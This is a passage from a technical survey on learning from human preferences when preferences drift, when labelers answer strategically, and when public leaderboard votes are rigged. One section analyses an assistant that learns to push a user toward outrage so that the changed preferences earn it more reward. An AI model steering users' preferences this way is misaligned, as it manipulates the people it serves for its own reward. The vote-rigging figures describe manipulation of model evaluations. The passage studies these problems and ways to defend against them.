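The proof splits the estimation error into a learning error, which comes from having finitely many noisy labels, and a tracking error, which comes from outdated ones. With $\gamma=1-\sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$, the policy's loss at time $T$ is at most of order

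$$d\,\sqrt{B_T}\;n^{-1/4},$$

up to logarithms. For a fixed budget, halving this bound takes 16 times as much data. If preferences keep moving at a steady rate, however, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the bound no longer shrinks as data accumulate.

The theorem seems too strong as stated. If the weights stay constant throughout the training data and reverse just before deployment, the total movement is fixed, so the bound goes to zero as the dataset grows. But no method could learn about the reversal, because labelers made no comparisons after it. The proof appears to fail where it compares two sums over time and leaves out how much the weights moved in each period. That comparison doesn't hold when most of the movement comes late. A guarantee of this kind is more plausible if the movement is spread evenly over time.

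In a simulation with eight features, Son and colleagues generated 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. The weights were constant for 33 steps, rotated over the next 33, then stayed constant. Non-Stationary Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) predicted more than 80% of current preferences correctly for discount factors from 0.5 to 0.97, which correspond to windows of 3 to 66 steps. Ordinary DPO did worst. A sliding window reached similar accuracy but needed more training steps and was more sensitive to its length. Because the weights were stable at the end, this is an easy test for any method that discounts or discards old data.

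They also tested Llama-2-7b-chat on three datasets with simulated drift. In the first, answers to survey questions moved gradually from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Accuracy on the final opinions was above 60% with discounting and around 55% without it. Adding the date to the prompt made little difference.

In the second dataset, one reward model labelled the comparisons before a certain date and another labelled those after it. The advantage of discounting reached about 20 percentage points when the change came late and reversed most labels. A change at step 81 of 100 leaves 20% of the data with current labels, but a discount factor of 0.95 gives those comparisons about 65% of the total weight. When the change reversed 70% of labels or fewer, discounting had little or no advantage.

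Preferences in the third dataset shifted from helpfulness to safety, and discounting raised accuracy by more than 10 points when the shift was gradual. In the tests with an abrupt shift, the formula for the discount factor used the true date of the change, which developers would have to estimate. Son and colleagues found that discounting did not reduce accuracy on data without drift, and they conclude that it is safe to use when drift is uncertain. The test supports this for one large dataset, but discounting 100 periods of data by a factor of 0.95 per period makes standard errors about 1.6 times as large, which would matter more with few labels.

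Developers could also track drift with the in-context method of Sun and colleagues by using a labeler's most recent choices as the examples. These examples act as a window, so including older ones still reduces noise but makes the estimate less current. Response times might allow a shorter window by making each example more informative.

### Choosing comparisons while preferences change

Research on dueling bandits studies learners who collect comparisons as preferences change. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner picks two of $K$ responses, $a_t$ and $b_t$, and observes one noisy choice between them. If $i_t^\star$ is the best response in round $t$, the learner's dynamic regret is

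$$\sum_{t=1}^T\tfrac12\Big[P_t(i_t^\star\text{ beats }a_t)+P_t(i_t^\star\text{ beats }b_t)-1\Big].$$

Kleine Buening and Saha (2022), in *ANACONDA*, give an example with two responses, one of which always wins in the first half of the rounds and the other in the second half. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner who always compares the first response with itself has a dynamic regret of 250, although no fixed response would have done better. They also point out that low dynamic regret is impossible without a limit on how much preferences change, because if the winner switches at random every round, any pair the learner picks has an average regret of 1/4 per round.

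Saha and Gupta (2021) prove regret bounds for two kinds of change in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*. Under abrupt change, the choice probabilities switch $S$ times and are otherwise constant. Gradual change is measured by the total variation $V$, the sum over rounds of the largest change in any choice probability. The last column below ignores constants and logarithms and assumes 10 responses, a million rounds, and $S$ or $V$ equal to 10.

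| Change | Order of dynamic regret | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, $S$ known | $\sqrt{SKT}$ | 0.010 |
| Abrupt, $S$ unknown | $S\sqrt{KT}$ | 0.032 |
| Gradual, $V$ known | $V^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 0.046 |

Saha and Gupta also prove that no algorithm can improve on the first and third rates by more than logarithmic factors. For gradual change, the loss per round is $(KV/T)^{1/3}$, which is the cube-root rate from the window calculation with $V/T$ as the drift per round and $1/K$ as the number of comparisons per response.

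Many changes in preferences don't affect which response is best. Kleine Buening and Saha describe a case where two inferior responses swap places every round while a third always beats both. The number of switches is then about $T$, but the best response never changes. Their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{S^\star T}$, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on $K$, where $S^\star$ counts only changes of the best response. It doesn't need $S^\star$ as an input, but it requires that some response beat all the others in each round.

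These algorithms maintain overlap by continuing to test responses that have done badly. Saha and Gupta's algorithm gives every response a small share of the total selection weight after each round. Kleine Buening and Saha's algorithm brings back eliminated responses at random times to check whether preferences have changed. A learner with a fixed dataset cannot retest responses. Dynamic regret is also a more forgiving measure than the loss at the end, since a reversal in the last round adds at most 1/2 to the total.

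### How often people change their answers

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how people's choices change over up to two weeks. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, based on eight features such as years on the waiting list and number of dependents. The study had five sessions of 60 comparisons each. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the sides of the patients shuffled. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

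On average, 6% to 20% of answers to a repeated pair differed from the person's usual answer, and more differed when the pair involved more trade-offs. This rate alone is weak evidence of drift, because a labeler with constant preferences who picks the better option 88% of the time would still differ from their usual answer 12% of the time. Comparing repeats within a session to repeats across sessions would help separate drift from noise, but the stability score combines the two.

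Better evidence comes from fitting a separate logistic model to each person's choices in each session. Agreement between a person's models from two sessions fell as the time between the sessions grew, with a rank correlation of $-0.12$. Sampling noise would lower agreement whatever the gap, so the decline suggests that some people's preferences changed, though the average effect was small.

Keswani and colleagues also trained neural networks to predict each person's choices. The error rate was 16 points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people who were stable on both measures. This gap may not reflect drift, because noisy answers are harder to predict even without it. The unstable group's errors also increased with the number of questions since training, which is stronger evidence of drift. The increase was significant for three of the four training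 sessions.

People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions, while the least stable group kept changing how much weight they gave to many features. Relying on fewer features could mean that people had settled on what matters, in which case developers should probably follow the later answers, or that they were tired, in which case developers should probably follow the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that one cannot tell from choices alone which explanation is right.

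The study says little about changes over months, which its authors expect to be larger. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes preferences as drifting during and after labeling, which is a problem when developers collect labels once and train on them repeatedly. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for following users for longer because they may judge an answer differently after acting on it. Such a change may come from new information rather than drift in the reward. For example, a user who liked a piece of financial advice may judge it differently after losing money, even if their goals haven't changed.

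### What repeated anchor comparisons can distinguish

The share of labelers who choose an answer can change even if nobody's preferences do. Suppose programmers prefer a terse answer to a detailed one 90% of the time, and other labelers do so 40% of the time. If the share of programmers rises from 20% to 60%, the terse answer's share of choices rises from 50% to 70%. New instructions can also change people's choices, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed while keeping the rewards fixed. If the prompts change, labelers' preferences can seem to have changed when they are only judging different tasks.

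Developers can separate these explanations with anchor comparisons, a fixed set of response pairs that labelers judge again in every period.

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| Noise | The same people judge the anchors twice within a short time |
| Changed preferences | The same people judge them again months later, under the same instructions |
| Turnover in labelers | New and continuing labelers judge them in the same period |
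| New instructions | Labelers get the old or new instructions at random in the same period |
| New prompts | Choices change in the rest of the data but not on the anchors |

Returning labelers make these tests more precise. Detecting a shift from 50% to 55% at two standard errors takes about 800 labelers in each period if they are different people. If the same people return, and 10% switch towards the response while 5% switch away from it, the net shift is still five points, but about 240 people are enough.

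Noise alone should produce equal numbers of switches in both directions. If different people's preferences drift in opposite directions, the net shift may also be zero. Drift would then show up as more changed answers after several months than after a few minutes, provided that people aren't answering from memory.

Anchors can detect changes only in the directions that their difference vectors span. Anchors about code, for example, would probably miss a change in preferences about poetry. Even good anchors cannot distinguish stronger preferences from fewer errors.

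### When the system changes the preferences

The drift discussed so far is independent of the trained system, but a system that people use every day may also influence what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this influence with a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It extends the standard model of an agent acting over many steps by giving the person's reward function a parameter $\theta$ that can change over time, partly because of the agent's actions. The same event can receive different rewards under different values of $\theta$, so developers have to decide which value counts.

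A news assistant might have a user who values a week of analysis at 1 and a week of outrage at 0. After two weeks of outrage, the user would value each further week of it at 3. Over ten weeks, analysis is worth 10. Outrage is worth 24 if we judge each week by the user's preferences at the time, and 0 if we judge every week by the original preferences. A system that maximises value by the user's preferences at the time will therefore choose outrage and change those preferences, even if it measures them accurately every week.

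Whether the assistant has a reason to change the user also depends on its planning horizon. If it looks only two weeks ahead, it gains 2 from analysis and nothing from outrage, so it has no reason to change the user. Over four weeks, outrage is worth 6 and analysis 4, so it does have a reason. Carroll and colleagues examine shorter horizons as a way to avoid undesirable influence. But the numbers would be the same if two tedious weeks of exercises gave the user a lasting enjoyment of mathematics. A short horizon, or a rule that always follows the original preferences, would prevent that change too.

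Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for changing preferences. They find that each definition either risks causing undesirable influence or is too risk-averse, and suggest that there may be no straightforward solution. They also show that methods that assume constant preferences can unintentionally reward influence on people's preferences.

Later work has adopted parts of this framework without settling which preferences to target. Son and colleagues target the most recent preferences and acknowledge that future users will then interact with a system trained on past preferences. Their system does not change after training, and their theory does not model how the system affects users. Keswani and colleagues think the choice between earlier and later preferences should depend on why they changed. They suggest asking people to explain their choices and showing them where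 their answers conflict.

To test whether the system changed people's preferences, developers could give a random group access to it and have people with and without access judge the same anchors before and after. If preferences move further in the group with access, the difference is an estimate of the system's influence. The experiment does not determine which preferences should count. Asking people afterwards may not settle that either, because the system may also have influenced the reasons they give.

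## Labelers who answer strategically

A strategic labeler chooses answers for their effect on the trained system rather than to report a preference. Even if the labeler's choices fit a linear reward and the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and the comparisons cover every direction, the data identify the weights that the labeler pretends to have.

### Two labelers and an average

Suppose developers fit a separate weight for how much each of two labelers values detail in a response, then train the system on the average of the two weights. The first labeler's true weight is 1 and the second's is 0. Each wants the average to be as close as possible to their own true weight.

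Honest answers would give an average weight of 0.5. If the second labeler is honest, the first can raise the average to 1 by reporting a weight of 2, which means picking the response with one more unit of detail 88% of the time instead of 73%. The second labeler can then bring the average down to 0 by reporting $-2$. The first then moves to 4 and the second to $-4$, and so on until both reach the limits the developers permit.

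If weights must lie between $-5$ and 5, the reports end at 5 and $-5$, and the average is 0. The second labeler gets exactly what they wanted, but only because the permitted range is centred on zero. With a range from $-5$ to 7, the reports would end at 7 and $-5$, and the average would be 1, which favours the first labeler. In general, the average ends up at the median of the two true weights and the midpoint of the range.

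The matrix $\Sigma$ doesn't contain the choices, so misreporting leaves it unchanged. The information matrix is still invertible and still correctly measures how precisely the choices determine the reported weight. When the first labeler reports 2, the data are the same as an honest labeler with a weight of 2 would produce, and 10,000 comparisons give a standard error of 0.03 around the wrong number.

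Knowing that labelers are strategic doesn't fully solve the problem either. With the range from $-5$ to 5, the first labeler ends up reporting 5 for any true weight above 0.

### Misreporting in pooled data

Pooled fits give labelers a similar reason to misreport because they implicitly compute a Borda count, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes. In the earlier case, 60 labelers rank three responses A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A.

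| Reports | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 120 | 140 | 40 |
| The 60 report A, C, B | 120 | 80 | 100 |
| The 40 also report C, B, A | 120 | 40 | 140 |

B ranks first if all the labelers answer honestly. The 60 can make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. The 40 like A least, so they then do better by making the same false claim, which puts C first. All 100 labelers now choose C over B in the data, although they all prefer B. They may not keep giving these answers, because the 60 could make A win again by answering honestly.

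### What strategyproofness costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models this problem with $k$ labelers, each with their own linear reward. Every labeler judges $n$ pairs that the developers chose in advance. A strategic labeler picks false weights and answers as a Bradley–Terry labeler with those weights would. The developers want the policy with the highest average reward across labelers, while each labeler wants the policy best by their own true weights. A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can expect to gain from false weights, whatever the others report.

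Existing methods fail this test even with unlimited data. Suppose two labelers have true weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the system must choose between response $a$ with features $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and response $b$ with features $(\tfrac34,0)$. Honest reports lead to $a$, which gives each labeler $\tfrac12$. If the first labeler instead reports $(1,-1)$, the system picks $b$, which raises the first labeler's reward to $\tfrac34$ and lowers the second's to 0. The same false report can also benefit the first labeler under MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off labeler.

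A single strategic labeler can do far more damage than this. Suppose ten labelers each give accuracy a weight of 0.5, and the largest permitted weight is 5. One response has a unit of accuracy. Another has slightly more than a unit of emoji, which nobody cares about, and a trace of a quality that only an eleventh labeler likes. By reporting a weight of 5 on emoji, the eleventh labeler outweighs the other ten together and gets the second response chosen, though it is nearly worthless to everyone. This works because the honest labelers' weights are far below the limit, which leaves room to exaggerate.

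Strategyproof methods can also choose responses with low average reward. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that if a deterministic voting rule can select at least three different options and no voter can ever gain by misreporting, the rule always picks the favourite of one fixed voter. Kleine Buening and colleagues turn any voting problem into a reward-learning problem by giving each response its own feature. Suppose the fixed labeler values response A at 1 and B at 0.99, while nine others value B at 1 and A at almost nothing. The rule picks A, which gives an average reward of about 0.1, although B would give about 1.

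In the worst case, any strategyproof method therefore gets at most $1/k$ of the achievable reward. The result extends to policies that choose at random. More comparisons don't help, because the proof already assumes that the method has access to the reported weights.

### The median rule

To get around this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem to cases where the average feature vectors that policies can achieve fill a box. A policy can then set the level of each feature independently. The best policy takes as much as possible of every feature with a positive weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one, so finding it only requires knowing whether each weight is positive or negative.

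If the developers knew the reported weights, they could take the median report for each feature. A labeler with a positive weight can't change the sign of the median by reporting a larger one. Reporting a negative weight could change the sign, but only in the direction the labeler dislikes, so reporting honestly is always a best choice.

In practice, the developers have to estimate the weights. The proposed algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, fits each labeler's weights separately by maximum likelihood and forms a confidence set around each estimate. It considers every median that these sets allow and picks the policy with the highest worst-case value, as in pessimistic estimation. Estimation errors can flip the sign of a median, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. With probability at least $1-\delta$, labeler $i$ gains at most

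$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \kappa_i=\max_\pi\|\bar\phi_\pi\|_{\Sigma_i^{-1}},$$

from misreporting, where $\Sigma_i$ is the matrix of that labeler's difference vectors.

This overlap condition is stricter than the usual one for pessimistic estimation, which requires the data to cover only the best policy. Here each labeler's data must cover every policy, because the other labelers' reports might lead to any of them. Misreporting can't change $\kappa_i$, but with 4,096 features, each labeler must judge at least 4,096 pairs before $\Sigma_i$ can be invertible.

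If everyone is honest, the policy's loss in average reward is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+C\,k\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\max_i\|\bar\phi_{\pi^\star}\|_{\Sigma_i^{-1}}.$$

The first term comes from using the median instead of the mean. According to the theorem, it vanishes as the number of labelers grows, but this is true only if the population's weights have the same mean and median, as in a symmetric distribution. In the earlier example where a minority of screen-reader users strongly dislike tables, the median favours tables however many labelers take part, and the average loss stays at 0.33.

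The second term grows with the number of labelers $k$, so if $k$ doubles, each person must make four times as many comparisons to keep the term constant. The factor $k$ is probably loose, because a median of several numbers can't move further than the number that moves most.

The bound also holds if labelers exaggerate their weights without changing the signs, which they may do without making themselves worse off. The mechanism therefore protects the choice of policy but doesn't identify the sizes of the weights. A developer who reused the fitted reward where features trade off against each other could get bad results.

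The median rule itself works only when there are no such trade-offs. For example, three labelers with weights $(2,\,0.6)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,\,0.2)$ might compare the same two responses, $a$ with features $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $b$ with $(\tfrac34,0)$. The median weights are $(1,\,0.6)$, which favour $a$. The first labeler prefers $b$ and can get $b$ chosen by reporting a second weight of 0, which lowers the median second weight to 0.2. The box condition rules this out, but with one prompt and 20 features it requires a response at each of the box's million or so corners, such as one that is both very complete and very short.

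### Nonlinear rewards and votes on single choices

Kleine Buening and colleagues leave nonlinear rewards to future work. For such rewards, a median of parameters may have no meaning. Take the earlier reward $r=abx$, and suppose three labelers all have the reward $6x$. If the fits return $(2,3)$, $(1,6)$ and $(-2,-3)$ for $(a,b)$, the medians are 1 and 3, and the combined reward is $3x$. The result depends on which of the equivalent parameter pairs each fit returns.

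Having labelers vote on the system's choices avoids this problem. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a system that repeatedly chooses between two given responses. They prove that settling each choice by a separate vote is strategyproof if extra support for a response never makes it less likely to win. Labelers can't gain by voting for the response they like less, and they can't exaggerate because a vote doesn't record how strongly they prefer a response. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume linear rewards and handle nonlinearity by adding features, but the argument depends only on which response each labeler prefers, so it works for any reward function.

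Two difficulties remain for language models. With three or more possible responses, majority preferences can form a cycle, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again. The system will also face choices no labeler has judged, so developers have to predict the votes from a model of each labeler. A false answer about one pair could then change the predicted votes on other pairs, which might give labelers a new reason to lie.

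Another option is to pick a labeler at random for each choice and do what that labeler prefers. This random dictatorship is strategyproof with any number of responses, since a labeler's answers matter only when that labeler decides alone. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable average reward when a small group feels strongly and a large majority mildly disagrees. In their data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, it lost only a limited share of that reward.

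They also prove that ordinary pooled training is strategyproof when labelers make no errors. This result is compatible with the Borda example because the system uses the reward differently. In their model, the system samples its choices from the fitted probabilities and faces the same mix of choices as in training, so on average its choices have the same effect as following a random labeler. If the system instead always takes the response with the highest reward, labelers again have a reason to misreport. Noise in their answers also gives them a reason, because a labeler who would honestly pick a response 73% of the time can roughly double their influence on that choice by picking it every time.

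### Paying labelers for agreement

Developers could also pay labelers to answer honestly, but they can't check a preference against a correct answer. Peer prediction addresses this by basing each person's payment on other people's answers. Earlier versions treated all tasks as interchangeable, which doesn't suit comparisons, since someone who prefers A to B and B to C is likely to prefer A to C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases its payment rule on this dependence.

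Suppose a labeler compares A with B. The rule brings in a third response, C, and two other labelers, one who compares C with B and one who compares C with A. Let $s=1$ if the first labeler picks A and $-1$ if they pick B. Let $s'$ and $s''$ be $1$ if the other two pick C and $-1$ otherwise. The first labeler receives

$$s\,s'-s\,s''.$$

A labeler's preference for A over B is evidence that A is good and B is bad. Others are then more likely to pick C over B than C over A, so the labeler should expect to earn more by reporting A. If all six rankings of the three responses are equally likely and people make almost no errors, the labeler earns on average about $0.67$ for an honest answer, about $-0.67$ for a reversed one, and nothing for a random one.

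The proof requires strong stochastic transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C more than half the time, A must beat C at a higher rate than either. Any reward with a strictly increasing, symmetric link satisfies this, so the proof doesn't need a linear reward or a known link. Labelers must also expect the responses to be equally good before they look, and their choices must not depend on who they are. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and labelers earn no more in any other equilibrium where everyone uses the same strategy. However, they earn just as much if everyone reverses every answer.

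The scheme also needs triangles in the comparison graph. Developers can add them to any set of pairs with at most six times as many comparisons, but a dataset with only two responses per prompt has none.

Chen, Feng and Yu applied the rule to existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. More than 75% of them would have received a positive average payment for their real rankings, compared with about 50% if everyone had answered at random. The researchers chose people of the same sex and similar age and background to reduce disagreement, but report that the rule still worked when they relaxed this selection.

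When labelers are divided into camps by opinion, the rule can reward lying. A labeler whose two peers both come from the opposite camp may earn more by giving that camp's answer.

The model also assumes that labelers care only about the payment. With the numbers above, each lie costs a labeler about 1.33 units of payment, or 133 units over 100 comparisons. If changing the system's behaviour is worth \$1,000 to the labeler, each unit must be worth at least \$7.50 to deter them. This calculation assumes that the other labelers are honest, which is doubtful if several of them share the same goal.

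Other payment rules directly address the motive to change the outcome. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* mentions mechanisms in the style of Vickrey, Clarke and Groves (VCG), which charge each participant for the loss their report causes to others. In the example where a false report of $(1,-1)$ raised the first labeler's reward from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac34$, it lowered the second labeler's reward by $\tfrac12$. Charging the first labeler for that loss would leave them with only $\tfrac14$. The rule requires rewards to be measured in money, and Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

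### Votes on public leaderboards

Anyone can vote on public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, and a high rank is valuable to the company behind a model. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested vote rigging offline with about 1.7 million historical votes on 129 models, and found that only a few hundred new rigged votes could improve a model's rank.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that moving a model up or down one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. Moving the lowest-ranked model it considers up four places takes 381 votes, while the same climb from fifth place takes 3,127. Low-ranked models are easier to move because they usually have fewer votes. Because the site decides which models appear, a manipulator needs many more conversations than votes, and operators can look for this extra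 activity.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) finds that the number of manipulated votes needed to manipulate a leaderboard grows roughly linearly with its total number of votes. A leaderboard with 5 million votes would thus require about 50 times as many manipulated votes as one with 100,000.

Standard errors shrink as votes accumulate, which can make a manipulated result look more certain. Suppose a model wins half of its honest votes. Adding about 2% more votes, all in its favour, raises its win rate to 51%. With 10,000 honest votes, that shift is twice the standard error. With a million, it is 20 times the standard error, so a confidence interval would exclude the true win rate by a wide margin.

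### Limits on total deviation

One can assume a limit on how much labelers misreport in total, without modelling why they do it. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns over $K$ rounds. In each round, $M$ sources compare the system's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. Each source's choice probabilities may deviate from the ideal ones in any way, as long as the absolute deviations add up to at most $\omega$.

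Their algorithm gives less weight to rounds in which its estimates are uncertain. Its total shortfall, measured in the probability of beating the reference policy, is of order

$$\sqrt{K/M}+\omega,$$

and they prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, up to logarithms. A standard method that treats every label as unbiased can lose on the order of $\omega\sqrt K$. With 10,000 rounds, 25 sources and $\omega=10$, and ignoring constants, this is 1,000 compared with 30.

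Additional sources stop helping much once $\omega$ exceeds $\sqrt{K/M}$. That threshold is 20 in this example, an average deviation of only 0.2 percentage points per round. A labeler whose weight is 1 but who reports 2 deviates by 15 points on every pair that differs by one unit. The total deviation then grows in proportion to $K$, and Shi and colleagues show that no method can then guarantee that the loss per round shrinks.

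These bounds therefore suit occasional errors or brief attacks, whatever the motive, but not a labeler who always misreports. Incentive models allow constant misreporting but rely on labelers acting in their own interest, so they don't cover someone who answers carelessly or out of malice. The two approaches also treat honest disagreement differently, because Shi and colleagues measure deviation from a single ideal preference, so a sincere labeler with unusual tastes uses up the budget just as a dishonest one does.

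### Learning from strategic players

Sometimes a learner can find out what strategic people want by changing the situation those people respond to. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. For example, a ranger plans patrols and a poacher decides where to go. The ranger wants to learn the poacher's reward to plan better patrols. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the follower is more likely to choose better actions but doesn't always do so.

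Suppose there are two sites, north and south, and the ranger patrols the north with probability $p$ and the south otherwise. Let $v$ be how much more valuable the north is to the poacher, and $c$ the cost of meeting the ranger. The log odds that the poacher goes north are

$$v-(2p-1)\,c.$$

If the ranger always splits patrols evenly, $p$ is one half and $c$ drops out. A poacher who goes north 73% of the time then reveals that $v=1$, but gives no evidence about $c$, however long the ranger watches. If the ranger sent 90% of patrols north, the poacher would go there 55% of the time with $c=1$, but 0.1% with $c=10$.

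Any other fixed value of $p$ also reveals just one combination of $v$ and $c$. Two different values identify both, because the vectors $(1,\,1-2p)$ then span the plane. This is the span condition for linear rewards, except that the ranger's own policy produces the difference vectors. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no fixed policy of the leader gives enough information to find a good policy, even with unlimited data.

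Their algorithm chooses each policy to add the most information, given the current estimate and the information matrix so far. After a warm-up phase and $K$ further rounds, the expected loss from planning with the learned reward is of order $\sqrt{d/K}$ up to logarithmic factors, which matches their lower bound. The warm-up can be very long because its length grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. In simulations of an anti-poaching task, the algorithm roughly matched or beat the alternatives, including methods that observed players already in equilibrium.

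The theory assumes that the follower's reward is linear in known features, that the leader knows how noisy the responses are, and that the follower responds sincerely to each policy. A poacher who knew the ranger was learning might avoid the better site for a while to mislead the ranger, and the estimates would then be wrong.

Developers could try something similar with labelers by varying how much each report counts. In the averaging example, if the second labeler reports 0 and the first labeler's report counts for a share $w$ of the average, the first labeler's best report is $1/w$, which is 2 at equal shares, 1.25 at a share of 80%, and the true value of 1 when that labeler decides alone. An honest labeler would report 1 every time, so a report that changes with $w$ is evidence that the labeler is answering strategically. The test works only if labelers believe the stated $w$ and don't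 realise that the developers will compare their answers.
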